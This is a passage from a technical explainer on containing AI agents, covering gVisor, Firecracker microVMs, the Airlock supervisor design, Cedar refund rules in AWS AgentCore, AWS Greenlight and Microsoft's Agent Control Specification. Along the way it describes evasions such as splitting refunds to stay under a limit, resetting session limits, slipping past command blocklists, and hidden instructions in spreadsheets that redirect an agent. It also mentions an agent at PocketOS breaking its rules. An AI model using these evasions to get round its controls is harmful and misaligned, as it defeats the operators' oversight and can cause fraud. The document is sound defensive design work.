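Rebuilding Linux also limits compatibility. Of the 350 system calls in gVisor's reference table, 274 have a full or partial implementation. The remaining 76 cause less trouble than you might expect, because many are alternatives to calls that work. A common example is `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for fast input and output, which gVisor disables by default. Most language libraries detect that it is missing and use older calls.

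Programs that depend on unusual parts of the kernel may fail under gVisor. According to gVisor's *Applications* guide, sandboxed code can't mount a disk itself or start a virtual machine with KVM, has only partial support for Linux's firewall rules, and can't use most special hardware, although NVIDIA's graphics processors work. A coding agent asked to test a device driver would therefore need something other than gVisor. The operator can limit the memory and processor time of the whole sandbox, but gVisor can't enforce separate limits on the processes inside it.

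Compatibility is better for everyday agent work. gVisor's developers test each release with the standard test suites of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go. The project also lists Claude Code and OpenClaw as programs that run, though it describes the list as a best effort and not a guarantee.

### How a microVM works

A virtual machine contains a complete operating system with its own kernel, the guest kernel. A host program called the virtual machine monitor starts the machine and imitates its hardware. On Linux, the monitor usually relies on KVM. The processor runs the guest's instructions directly but confines them to the memory that the host assigned to the machine. When the guest needs something from outside, such as a device, the processor stops it and returns control to the host, which is called a VM exit.

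If the support agent's script opens `/orders.csv` in a microVM, the guest kernel handles the whole call. It looks up the path in its own file system on a virtual disk. If the contents aren't already in memory, the guest's disk driver writes a request for the blocks it needs into memory shared with the monitor, then signals the monitor. The monitor reads those blocks from a file on the host and copies them into the shared memory. The host therefore receives requests for numbered blocks, not for a file called `orders.csv`.

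An attacker who uses a Linux bug to take over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker must also find a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor. Each device the monitor emulates adds code that handles requests from a possibly hostile guest, so a monitor with fewer devices exposes less code to attack.

#### Firecracker and Kata Containers

QEMU, a widely used virtual machine monitor, emulates many kinds of hardware and had over 1.4 million lines of code by 2020. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon Web Services kept KVM but replaced QEMU with a much smaller monitor of its own. Amazon wanted both the isolation of virtual machines and the low overhead of containers, so that it could run short programs from many customers on the same servers.

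Firecracker began as a copy of crosvm, a monitor that Google wrote for ChromeOS, according to LWN. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* puts it at about 50,000 lines of code, 96 percent fewer than QEMU. It is written in Rust, which, like Go, prevents most memory errors. According to AWS's announcement, Firecracker at launch offered the guest only a network device, a disk and a keyboard whose only button resets the machine. It did not emulate a BIOS, the firmware that starts a normal PC. Leaving these parts out also shortens start-up, which the announcement put at under 125 milliseconds. Amazon can therefore give each customer's program its own microVM.

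Kata Containers runs normal container images inside a virtual machine instead of directly on the host's kernel. An operator who already uses containers can therefore add a guest kernel without repackaging the software. Agache and colleagues list Kata among the projects built on QEMU, but it can also use Firecracker.

### Which code each design has to trust

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
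| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel that answers the code | The host's Linux kernel | The Sentry, in Go | A guest Linux kernel, in C |
| Route to the host | Any system call that the filter permits | A restricted set of calls by the Sentry | A few virtual devices, and KVM |
| What an attacker usually has to defeat | The host's kernel | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | The guest kernel, then Firecracker or KVM |
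| Needs virtualization hardware | No | Only with the KVM method | Yes |
| Memory | The host assigns it as needed | The host assigns it as needed | The operator sets the machine's size in advance |

gVisor and microVMs both put a second barrier behind the first, but they use different code for each barrier. gVisor's Sentry is harder to exploit through memory errors than a guest Linux kernel. The guest kernel is real Linux, though, so it runs almost everything, and a microVM doesn't rely on it to protect the host. If code in a microVM already has administrator rights in the guest, it can attack the virtual devices without first exploiting the guest kernel.

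gVisor's *Security Model* disputes the idea that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself. Its developers point out that the code imitating devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that monitors often run without a sandbox of their own. Firecracker largely answers both complaints. It imitates very few devices, and its launcher confines the monitor with chroot, namespaces and a seccomp filter. gVisor's developers in turn describe the set of calls that the Sentry can make to the host as "not trivial".

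gVisor's own introduction describes virtual machines as the gold standard of isolation, and its main objection to them is their overhead. This praise carries some weight because it comes from a rival project, though it isn't a measurement. Moving from an ordinary container to either gVisor or a microVM probably matters more than the choice between the two.

### Separate kernels for agents' code

OpenAI used gVisor for model-written code well before today's agents existed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) describes testing programs written by Codex, an early model that later gave its name to the coding agent. The programs ran inside gVisor, with firewall rules that blocked any connection the experiment didn't need.

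gVisor has since been used at a larger scale. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The gVisor project now markets itself for this use, with a home page titled *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. It also offers a way to trace events inside a sandbox and detect intrusions.

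Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines, now has a project called Agent Sandbox that lets an operator create an isolated environment for an agent using gVisor or Kata. The project's documentation recommends gVisor where the host can't run one virtual machine inside another. Such hosts are common, because most servers that companies rent from cloud providers are themselves virtual machines. Google's managed version, GKE Agent Sandbox, uses gVisor on Google's own Kubernetes service.

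The extra kernel complicates some routine work. Developers often connect directly to a container by forwarding a network port to it, but this doesn't work with gVisor or Kata. Agent Sandbox instead provides a router that receives all the traffic and uses an identifier in each request to send it to the right sandbox.

### Airlock: separating the supervisor from the agent

In most agent sandboxes, the supervisor that checks network requests also holds the credentials and keeps the logs, and it usually runs on the host. If the agent's code escapes the sandbox and takes over the host, it can therefore change the network rules, read the credentials and delete the logs.

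In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) from Imperial College London and Microsoft try to protect the supervisor even then. They put the agent and the supervisor in two separate confidential virtual machines. A host can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, but the processor and its firmware prevent this in a confidential one, so someone who controls the host can't read or alter what is inside.

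The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It has two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine operates both. If the support agent's script tries to contact the payment service, this happens:

1. A helper process in the agent's machine catches the attempt and passes it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the user's policy.
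3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection through its own network card. As with Claude Code's masking, it also swaps the agent's placeholder credential for the real one.
4. For an encrypted web connection, the supervisor first waits until an outside service has stored a record of it. This service only accepts new entries and never changes old ones.

If the script takes over the kernel of its own machine and replaces the helper process, it can send the supervisor any request. The supervisor still checks each one, including file requests, so its file rules would hold even though Landlock rules inside the agent's machine would not. If the attacker also takes over the supervisor's machine, the stored records of earlier connections survive.

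These guarantees depend on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine working correctly. The firmware includes the researchers' own changes, and the supervisor's machine includes a full Linux kernel and the software that processes the agent's requests. The user must also choose a suitable policy. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial-of-service attacks, and misuse of services that the agent is allowed to use. They also acknowledge that an approved service may leak a credential by repeating it in a reply.

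No processor with the required Arm features was on sale when the paper was written, so the team used an emulator to check that Airlock works. They measured its speed on a small development board that imitates part of the hardware in software, where the average task took 7 percent longer. The security claims come from an analysis of the design, so Airlock is a promising prototype that still needs testing against real attackers on processors with the required features.

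### Planning for the worst a task can do

Host-kernel restrictions work best when somebody can predict what a program will need. gVisor's introduction argues that a seccomp filter protects well only if someone trims it to the system calls one particular program makes. A filter loose enough for every program leaves most of the kernel exposed. This trimming is nearly impossible for an agent's code, because nobody knows in advance what the model will write.

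A separate kernel doesn't require that prediction. The second barrier stays the same whatever system calls the script makes, including ones that no developer expected, and whether the code is a harmless calculation, an honest mistake or a deliberate attack. The boundary also doesn't depend on how well the model behaves, which is hard to measure and may change with the next version. Abdollahi and colleagues similarly argue that training a model to resist hidden instructions lowers the risk but gives no guarantee, so they design for an agent that is malicious from the start.

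The same reasoning can guide what an operator puts inside the sandbox. Companies usually assign permissions by role, which gives the shop's support agent all its credentials at once. A script from a hostile package can then use every one of them, including for things the agent doesn't normally do.

The alternative is to consider each task separately and assume its code is hostile. The operator works out the worst the code could do with the files, credentials and connections in its sandbox, then removes access until that outcome is tolerable. Reading the customer's spreadsheet requires one file and no network. In a new microVM that contains only that file, the worst the script can do is waste processor time and return a false answer. As with Sandlock's stages, a false answer could still lead to a wrongful refund, but the script can't steal the other customers' records because the microVM doesn't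 contain them.

This favours many short-lived sandboxes over one that serves the agent all day. gVisor's developers similarly recommend separate sandboxes for different customers' work. An attacker who controls the sandbox for one complaint then gets only that customer's data. Short start-up times make frequent replacement practical, which is one reason to prefer Firecracker to a traditional virtual machine.

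#### Where the argument runs out

An operator's estimate of the worst case is only as good as their knowledge of what the sandbox contains. A new virtual machine would not have contained the token that caused the damage at PocketOS, unless somebody had copied in the whole directory for convenience. gVisor's command for quick trials, `runsc do`, by default lets the sandboxed program read the host's entire file system, including any keys stored there, even though the separate kernel is working as intended.

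A sandbox also doesn't stop an attacker from using a valid credential inside it. gVisor's introduction acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program still has access to whatever the operator gave that program. According to the *Performance Guide*, a sandbox does little for a trusted database, because the users' data is already inside and a thief doesn't need to break out. The same applies to an agent whose sandbox contains the whole customer table.

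Separate kernels also don't mean separate hardware: sandboxes on one physical machine share its processor, so side channels between them remain possible.

Some tasks are inherently dangerous. An agent that pays refunds, for example, must be able to send money. The operator can move the payment credential out of the sandbox, as Airlock does, but if the policy approves the payment service, the supervisor will add the real credential to fraudulent refunds too. To limit the damage, the operator still needs something like the shop's refund rule, which would let a hijacked agent steal only small sums, and only against real orders.

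## The case for access rules run by the platform

A sandbox can keep the payment credential away from the support agent's script, but something still has to decide which refunds to pay. Cloud companies now offer gateways that enforce these decisions. A gateway is a service that sits between the agent and its tools and forwards a request only if a policy engine allows it.

Amazon announced one such system, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025. AgentCore is the platform where Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers build and run agents. Amazon's example of a rule was a ban on refunds above $1,000, which would suit the online shop.

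### From the tool call to the payment service

Suppose the shop's customer has signed in and complained, and the agent has concluded that the shop owes her $450 on one order. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a similar refund through AgentCore. In the shop it would go like this:

1. When the customer signs in, the shop's login service issues a token, a signed record of facts about her, including her customer number.
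2. The model outputs a tool call that names the refund tool and gives the order number, the customer number and the amount. The agent's runtime sends the call to the gateway with the token. The call uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which agents list and call tools.
3. The gateway turns the two into an authorization request with four parts. The principal is the user whom the token identifies, the action is the refund tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context contains the arguments of the call. Other facts from the token become tags on the principal.
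4. The policy engine evaluates its rules against this request and answers allow or deny. AgentCore logs the decision.
5. If the answer is allow, the gateway calls the refund service and returns the result to the agent. If it is deny, the refund service never receives the call.

The gateway receives the customer number in both the token and the tool call, and a good rule compares the two. The login service put the number in the token, and the model can't change it there without breaking the signature. The model supplies the number in the tool call, and may have taken it from malicious text in a spreadsheet.

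#### Who holds the credentials

The agent never needs the payment credential. The gateway runs under an execution role, an AWS identity with its own permissions. According to AWS's documentation, this role reads the stored secrets and calls the services behind the gateway. If the role lacks the permissions to evaluate rules, every tool call fails, including calls the rules would allow.

Whoever takes over the gateway's role gets everything the role can reach. Jinno (2025), in *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, compared two gateways while tracking down an error. The one built from AWS's official instructions had a role with no limit on which stored secrets it could read or which functions it could run. A company that wants least privilege for its agents therefore has to apply it to the gateway too.

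The company can also add interceptors, small programs of its own that change a request before the policy engine evaluates it. In an AWS example republished as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an interceptor replaces the user's token with credentials that work for only one client organization, and adds information to the request. Because the engine evaluates the changed request, a bug in the interceptor can cause the engine to make the wrong decision.

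#### What the agent sees after a denial

The gateway answers a forbidden call with an ordinary tool result marked as an error. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* gives an example message that includes the reason policy enforcement blocked the call: no policy applied to it. The runtime adds this result to the transcript, so the model can explain the refusal to the customer, hand the case to a person, or try again with other arguments. For example, after failing to refund $2,000, it might try two refunds of $1,000.

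When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the rules would never permit. Jinno's gateways returned an empty list when they had no rules. The gateway may still block a particular call to a listed tool, because it compiles the list before it receives the call's arguments.

These checks cover only tools. An MCP server can also offer resources, which are data for the agent to read, and prompts, which are reusable instructions. AgentCore lets both through, whatever the rules. If the shop offered its customer records as a resource, no rule in the policy engine could stop the agent from reading them.

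### A refund rule in Cedar

AgentCore's rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS introduced in 2023, according to S&P Global (2026). A rule that allows refunds of up to $1,000, and only for the customer who has signed in, could look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
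)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.customerId == principal.getTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

The part in round brackets limits the rule to signed-in users, the refund tool and the shop's own gateway. The conditions then require that the token contains a customer number, that the number in the tool call matches it, and that the amount is no more than 1,000.

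The comparison sign in the last condition is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule uses `<` instead of `<=`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

#### Default deny, and why a forbid rule wins

Suppose the shop has also had trouble with fraudsters who ask for refunds as gift cards. It adds a second rule:

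```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when { context.input.payTo == "gift_card" };
```

Customer C-4417 has signed in, and the agent requests five refunds:

| Requested refund | Does the permit rule match? | Does the forbid rule match? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $450 for C-4417, to her bank card | Yes | No | Allow |
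| $1,000 for C-4417, to her bank card | Yes | No | Allow |
| $2,000 for C-4417, to her bank card | No | No | Deny |
| $450 for C-9021, to a bank card | No | No | Deny |
| $450 for C-4417, as a gift card | Yes | Yes | Deny |

Neither rule covers a $2,000 refund, and the policy engine denies any request that no rule permits. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It can surprise people who write rules in plain English. Amazon's example, to block refunds above $1,000, is naturally written as a forbid rule. With that rule alone, the engine would deny every refund, because no rule permits the smaller ones.

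Even when the engine denies everything by default, a forbid rule guards against later mistakes. A colleague might add a permit rule that gives the shop's best customers refunds of up to $5,000 and forget about gift cards. If permit rules took precedence, the new rule would allow the old fraud again. In Cedar the forbid rule still applies, so a reviewer can read it alone and know that no other rule cancels it. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends forbid rules for legal requirements and emergency shutdowns.

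A forbid rule can have exceptions, which follow the word `unless`. An exception only switches off that forbid rule, so the request still needs a separate permit rule.

Cedar is deliberately less powerful than a programming language. Its rules can't loop, open files, make system calls or use the network. *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an AWS text republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, points out that an engine can therefore evaluate rules from an untrusted author without a sandbox. These limits also make rules easier to analyse mathematically, and AWS Greenlight depends on that analysis.

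#### What the refund rule can't check

The rule compares customer numbers but doesn't check who placed the order. A hijacked agent could send the signed-in customer's number with a stranger's order number, and the rule would allow it. Either the refund service has to check the order's owner, or an interceptor has to look up the owner and add it to the request.

Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so the rule would allow ten refunds of $1,000 in a row. AgentCore's temporal policies partly address this by taking into account the session a call belongs to. The gateway recognizes a session by an identifier that the calling software creates and sends with every request. If the agent's own code chose the identifier, a hijacked agent could presumably start over in a new session, so trusted software should choose it.

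AWS later added limits on how much each user can consume, according to an AWS announcement reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. The limits cover the number of requests and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and how long a connection stays open. None of them is set in dollars, so a refund service that rejects a second payment for the same order is a more direct protection.

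Some simple rules are also awkward to express. According to AWS's overview, AgentCore's rules don't support date and time comparisons. A rule that opens a file only at certain hours, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, would need an interceptor to supply the time in a form the rule can use.

### How AWS Greenlight looks for conflicting rules

A person can check two refund rules by reading them, but not the thousands of policies that agents at LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company, must follow. Lenders receive these policies from government agencies, investors and banks. LoanLogics is among the companies that plan to use AWS Greenlight, a service AWS released as a preview in December 2026.

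With AWS Greenlight, a team first chooses source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it, as Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* explains. Greenlight then analyses the draft and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. Once people approve the rules, Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. By default, an agent cannot use any tools or reach any network destinations.

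The analysis uses automated reasoning, in which software applies mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Suppose the shop's finance handbook requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, but the Cedar rule lets the agent refund up to $1,000 without approval. A tester who tries $450 and $2,000 finds nothing wrong, because the handbook and the Cedar rule both allow the first amount and the agent can't pay the second.

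Automated reasoning treats the two rules as formulas and searches for a request that satisfies the Cedar rule but violates the handbook, such as a $700 refund without approval. Such a request is called a counterexample, and it shows the team where the rules disagree. If no counterexample exists, the search proves that the rules agree for every amount, including amounts nobody thought to test.

AgentCore's policy editor does some of this for individual rules. According to the AWS News Blog, it flags rules that are too loose, too strict, or impossible to satisfy, such as a rule for refunds both below $500 and above $1,000. Greenlight also checks for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access, and for sequences of calls that break a rule.

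#### What the proof covers

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, claimed in his keynote that an agent cannot break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Shawn Bice, the vice president responsible for AI services, described the guarantee more carefully in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He explained that the proof holds only for the rules and the system that the organization has modelled, and called Greenlight one tool among several.

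Bice's version is the accurate one. A proof that the agent never refunds more than $1,000 doesn't help if the shop meant the limit to be $100. The proof also may not hold for the real system if the model of that system leaves out a second refund tool. A language model drafts the rules, so the people who approve them have to notice where the draft departs from the handbook.

Garman's argument for Greenlight begins with how small errors add up. In the version that Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent*, an agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time has only about a 37 percent chance of making 1,000 decisions in a row without a mistake. The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent. But rules catch only the errors that break a rule. If a shop owes a customer $90 and the agent refunds $900, the policy engine allows the refund unless a rule forbids it.

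Garman's main example has a similar limit. Delta Air Lines hopes to use Greenlight when it rebooks passengers after a cancelled flight, with rules such as keeping a family of four together. A gateway can block a booking that would separate the family, but it can't book a missing seat. If the agent books three seats and then stops, it has made no forbidden call, but one child has no flight. The rule would have to require booking the whole group in a single action, or a person would have to complete the booking.

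Companies named at the launch described plans, so there are no results yet to set beside AWS's claims.

### Passing on the user's own permissions

The service that receives a request can also refuse it. Most databases and business applications already have rules about which employee may see what, but these rules don't help if an agent uses one powerful account for every user. AWS solves this by attaching the user's identity to everything the agent does for that user.

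Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes an AWS example in which sales and finance staff share an agent. When an employee signs in, the login service puts her department in her token. AgentCore checks the token before the request reaches the agent. When the agent queries DynamoDB, an AWS database, it can access only her department's records. The agent also uses Salesforce, which applies its own sharing rules to her.

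Suppose the agent is working for a salesperson when a hidden instruction in a document leads it to request the finance department's invoices. The database denies the request because the salesperson isn't allowed to read them either. Nobody had to predict the attack or write a rule for it. The company also doesn't have to copy its existing permissions into a new policy engine and keep the two consistent.

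The protection that platform-run access rules provide depends on each service's own controls. AWS's document search, Bedrock Knowledge Bases, limits results by labels such as department, but the application has to apply the filter. AWS recommends separate document collections, each with its own access policy, for companies that need stricter isolation.

An employee's permissions may also be too broad for an agent. If a developer can delete the production database, an agent that inherits the developer's access can too. According to Observer, Garman wrote in November that an agent should have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and often fewer.

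The shop has the reverse problem. The customer may read her own orders but may not approve her own refund, so an agent with only her permissions couldn't refund her. The shop could use her permissions for the database query and rely on the Cedar rule for the refund, which gives the agent a small power she doesn't have.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

A rule about a single tool call may not account for what happened earlier in the conversation. In Microsoft's example, an agent with a credential for the chat service Slack can harmlessly post a meeting summary, but the same credential becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source alternative to Cedar, with rules written in a language called Rego. Microsoft argues that engines such as these do not model an agent's loop, so somebody has to decide when to consult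 them and which facts to supply.

Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026. It defines eight points at which software can check an agent's work: at start-up, when the user's input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when the agent produces its final output, and at shutdown. At each point, the agent's runtime passes in a snapshot of the session, which can include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far, and any approvals. Classifiers or other language models may add assessments. A policy engine then decides whether to allow the step, allow it with a warning, deny it or escalate it.

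In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent may not write to people outside the company. A configuration file, called a manifest, sets a Rego rule to run before each tool call. When the agent tries to email an outside address, ACS passes the arguments to the rule and returns a denial. Programs in Python and Node load the same manifest and get the same decision, so a company can change its agent framework without rewriting its rules.

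For the support agent, the check after each tool call may be the most useful. If a careless query returned every customer's records, a rule could remove the other customers' rows before they entered the transcript. An email rule could block any message to an outside address after the agent had read another customer's data.

ACS depends more on the agent's own software than a gateway does. The runtime creates the snapshot, calls ACS and carries out the decision. If an attacker controls the runtime, or a developer forgets to include an earlier tool call in the snapshot, the rule is applied to false or incomplete information. Pirch and colleagues found that access checks and text processing ran at the same privilege level in all four agents they examined, and ACS would have the same weakness in an agent built that way. The specification does require a denial when a rule or one of its inputs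 fails, so an error in the policy engine doesn't let the action through.

ACS is a standard format for rules and for the points where software applies them. ACS alone doesn't put those rules out of the agent's reach, which AgentCore's gateway is meant to do. Microsoft offers a toolkit that combines ACS with identity checks and sandboxing.

### Harm through services the agent may use

The main argument for access rules is that an attacker who controls an agent often has no reason to escape its sandbox, because the attacker is much more interested in the services the agent can access than in the sandbox's temporary files. Snoeck points out in *Sandboxes Are Not Security* that a perfectly isolated agent with valid credentials can still delete a table in the production database, email every customer, or rent a hundred graphics processors. Snoeck proposes a gateway that calls services on the agent's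 behalf and monitors how it uses each credential.

Snoeck overstates his case when he writes that agents are trusted code with untrusted instructions, and that sandboxes address the older problem of hostile programs. This describes an agent that only calls a few fixed tools, but a coding agent also runs untrusted code, such as packages from strangers. His main point holds even where a sandbox keeps the credentials outside, as Airlock does, because a fraudulent request still succeeds unless somebody checks what it is for.

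Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, makes a narrower argument that applies only to shared agents, which a company builds for one task and runs as a service. It recommends a sandbox for local agents, which individual employees set up on their own machines, because these can use the command line, the employee's files and the network. A shared agent affects the world only through its tools, which are mostly ordinary web services. Companies already know how to secure web services, so Octopus concludes that the term "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents.

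Octopus acknowledges that shared agents fit closely with what its own product does. Its distinction is still useful, because whether access rules are enough depends on the agent's tools. The shop's support agent is a shared agent, and rules could cover its refunds and emails well. But it also writes Python and runs it on a customer's spreadsheet, and the shop needs a sandbox for that tool, however it secures the others.

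Where the rules are enforced also matters. In *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Help Net Security reports on guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, that calls denying tool calls by default the most critical pattern for securing agents, because it works even when the model misbehaves or an attacker has altered the prompt. Four of the five people who wrote the guidance work for AWS, and it recommends AWS's Cedar, so it isn't independent support for AWS's approach. It also recommends Open Policy Agent, which is not an AWS product.

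When a platform enforces the rules, one rule can cover many agents. AgentCore applies each rule to every gateway that is attached to the policy engine and within the rule's scope. If the shop adds an agent for telephone orders, its security team can extend the same refund limit to that agent. Otherwise, as Microsoft describes it, each team writes its own checks in prompts and application code, and a security team has no single place to review them.

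A central policy engine also records decisions in one place. AgentCore logs allowed actions as well as blocked ones, so the shop can later find out which user and tool were involved in a suspicious refund. Before enforcing a new rule, the shop can run the engine in a mode that only logs what the rule would have done. This reveals legitimate refunds that the rule would block, but it provides no protection in the meantime.

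Finally, the agent can't edit the rules, or break them as the PocketOS agent did. An agent behind a gateway can't change the $1,000 refund limit, whatever text it outputs. UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents* adds that under Greenlight the agent can't see the rules either.

This holds only while the agent has no other way to reach the policy engine. AgentCore's rules are settings in a customer's AWS account, and anyone with sufficient rights there can change them or switch the engine to logging only. A support agent should never have such rights, but a coding agent that deploys software to the same account might. Greenlight comes as a plugin for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, where a developer types "govern my agent" to get suggested rules. The coding agent can help draft the rules, as long as a person approves them and the agent can't deploy them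 alone.

### Objections to leaving control with one platform

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that AgentCore applies familiar security practices to agents, but that control gets harder outside AWS. Large companies run agents on several clouds and inside other suppliers' software. If each cloud and product has its own rules and logs, nobody can see everything the agents are doing, and van der Hout doesn't think the industry has fully solved this.

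This could happen quite easily in the shop. The Cedar rule limits refunds by the support agent on AWS. If the shop's accounting software later gets its own agent with access to the payment service, the rule won't apply to that agent.

The best reply is to enforce the most important limits in the service that does the work. If the payment service rejects refunds above $1,000, the limit applies to every agent and to people as well. Passing on the user's permissions works the same way, since Salesforce applies its sharing rules wherever the agent runs. However, many outside services offer only coarse permissions, like those of the PocketOS token, so a gateway may be the only place where a customer can add a finer rule.

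Dependence on one supplier is a second concern. AWS can provide the models, the runtime, the gateway, the policy language, the software that checks requests against the rules, and the decision logs. S&P Global describes AgentCore's services as tightly integrated with the rest of AWS, and presents this as a benefit for companies in regulated industries. That integration also makes leaving AWS expensive, and a single error by AWS could affect both the agent and its controls at once.

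Open policy languages reduce this dependence. Anyone can run Cedar on their own computers, Open Policy Agent is independent of the big cloud providers, and Microsoft has published ACS under the permissive MIT licence. But an open language doesn't make a rule fully portable. The shop's refund rule names AgentCore's type of user and a particular AWS gateway, so the shop would have to rewrite the rule's first lines for another platform. The $1,000 limit and the comparison of customer numbers would carry over if the new platform supplied the same facts. ACS is meant to standardize those facts, though the version in Microsoft's example is still a beta.

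Van der Hout also argues that a customer who gets the infrastructure, runtime and security controls from one provider still needs independent ways to test whether those controls work. The provider's logs aren't enough, because if a fault let a call bypass the policy engine, the log of the engine's decisions might not record it.

A customer can do some of this testing with little effort. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* ends with two requests to a gateway that allows refunds below $1,000. The request for $500 should succeed, and the one for $2,000 should fail. The shop could repeat this test after every change and compare the results with the payment service's records. It should also try requesting a refund for another customer and reaching the payment service from the agent's sandbox without going through the gateway.

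Jinno's investigation shows why outside testing is worthwhile. When he attached a policy engine to an existing gateway, AWS didn't update the gateway's permissions, so the engine couldn't evaluate any rules. The gateway returned an error when he requested its list of tools, so the fault exposed nothing, but the error didn't mention permissions and the log didn't help. He found the cause only after turning on tracing, which showed a refused request and pointed to missing permissions, and then comparing the gateway's role with that of another gateway. Jinno was one practitioner using an early preview, and he tested configuration, not how AgentCore would stand up to an attacker.

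Customers can check their own rules and settings in this way, but they can't inspect the gateway's internal code or vet the AWS employees who have access to it. They can either rely on outside auditors for that or run an open-source policy engine themselves and take on the work the platform would have done.

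## What isolation and access rules each fail to see

The shop's support agent now has a sandbox for its code and a policy engine for its refunds. Suppose a hidden instruction in a customer's spreadsheet leads the agent to refund $450 on an order she paid the correct price for. The refund breaks no rule, because she placed the order and the amount is below the $1,000 limit. The table shows what would be visible to each control if the refund passed through it.

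| Control | What it observes | What it can't determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVM | Packets leaving through a virtual network card | Which program sent them |
| Host-kernel sandbox | A connection to the payment service's address | Whether the request looks up an order or pays money |
| Web proxy that decrypts traffic | The request's type, host and path | The amount, if the proxy reads only headers |
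| Policy engine at a gateway | The refund tool, the customer, the order number and the amount | Whether the shop overcharged her |
| Payment service | The order's price, its owner and any earlier refund | Whether her complaint is true |

Better rules for the microVM or the kernel wouldn't catch this mistake, because the price of the order never reaches them. The payment service is most likely to catch it, since it could compare the price she paid with the listed price.

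The policy engine is less effective when the agent runs code. For example, the agent might call a tool named `run_python` with a script meant to total the spreadsheet. The gateway receives the script as text, but a script can assemble a command or download more code while it runs. As NVIDIA's team warned, a rule that permits the call permits whatever the script does. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* notes that a production script that reads a log file generally has the same permissions as one that deletes it.

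A script must make a system call to open a file or connection, so the kernel can check each request without predicting what the script will do. Controlling system calls therefore covers everything the code does to the machine, whereas controls on tool calls can apply business rules, but only to the few actions that have their own tool.

Some designs work at a level in between. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that operate a web browser, checks web requests rather than clicks and keystrokes. According to Rashidi's (2026) survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, ceLLMate's developers reason that any change on a website must eventually reach the site's server as a request. Checking requests works best when their meaning is clear. It is easier to write a rule about "post to the refund page" than about a mouse click at certain coordinates, but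 somebody still has to learn what each site's requests do.

### Why a command's name is a poor boundary

Many agents check the text of a command before running it. A developer might forbid `curl`, a common program for transferring data over the network. This stops an agent that uses `curl` by default, but Python's standard library can send the same data, and a hostile script can copy `curl` to a file with another name.

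This is why Wang and Zheng don't count name matching as containment in Sandlock. Their sample policy only flags a command that mentions `curl`. A comment in the sample calls removing network access the real control, since that applies to every program regardless of its name.

Lists of forbidden commands also do badly in practice. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposes ways around such a list and a sandbox tests whether they work. Its developers collected 1,709 lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0 and 98.6 percent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Real developers wrote these lists, so the result is more telling than a test on invented examples. However, the study measured how many lists could be bypassed, not how often agents bypass them.

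A list of permitted commands is safer because it blocks any command that isn't on it. But most coding agents need Python, a build tool or a package installer, all of which run other code. Once one of them is on the list, the check has the same weakness as the `run_python` rule.

### Checks that go stale

A correct check can still fail if the thing it approved changes before the agent uses it. In the previous examples, this happened in a program's memory within a fraction of a second. An agent's task may take minutes or hours, which leaves much more time for something to change.

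For example, a developer reads `report.py` and approves the command `python report.py`. Before the command runs, another process rewrites the file, so Python runs code she hasn't read. The command she approved names the file but doesn't fix its contents. Similarly, the support agent may look up an order and find no earlier refund. A human colleague then refunds the customer, and a minute later the agent refunds her again.

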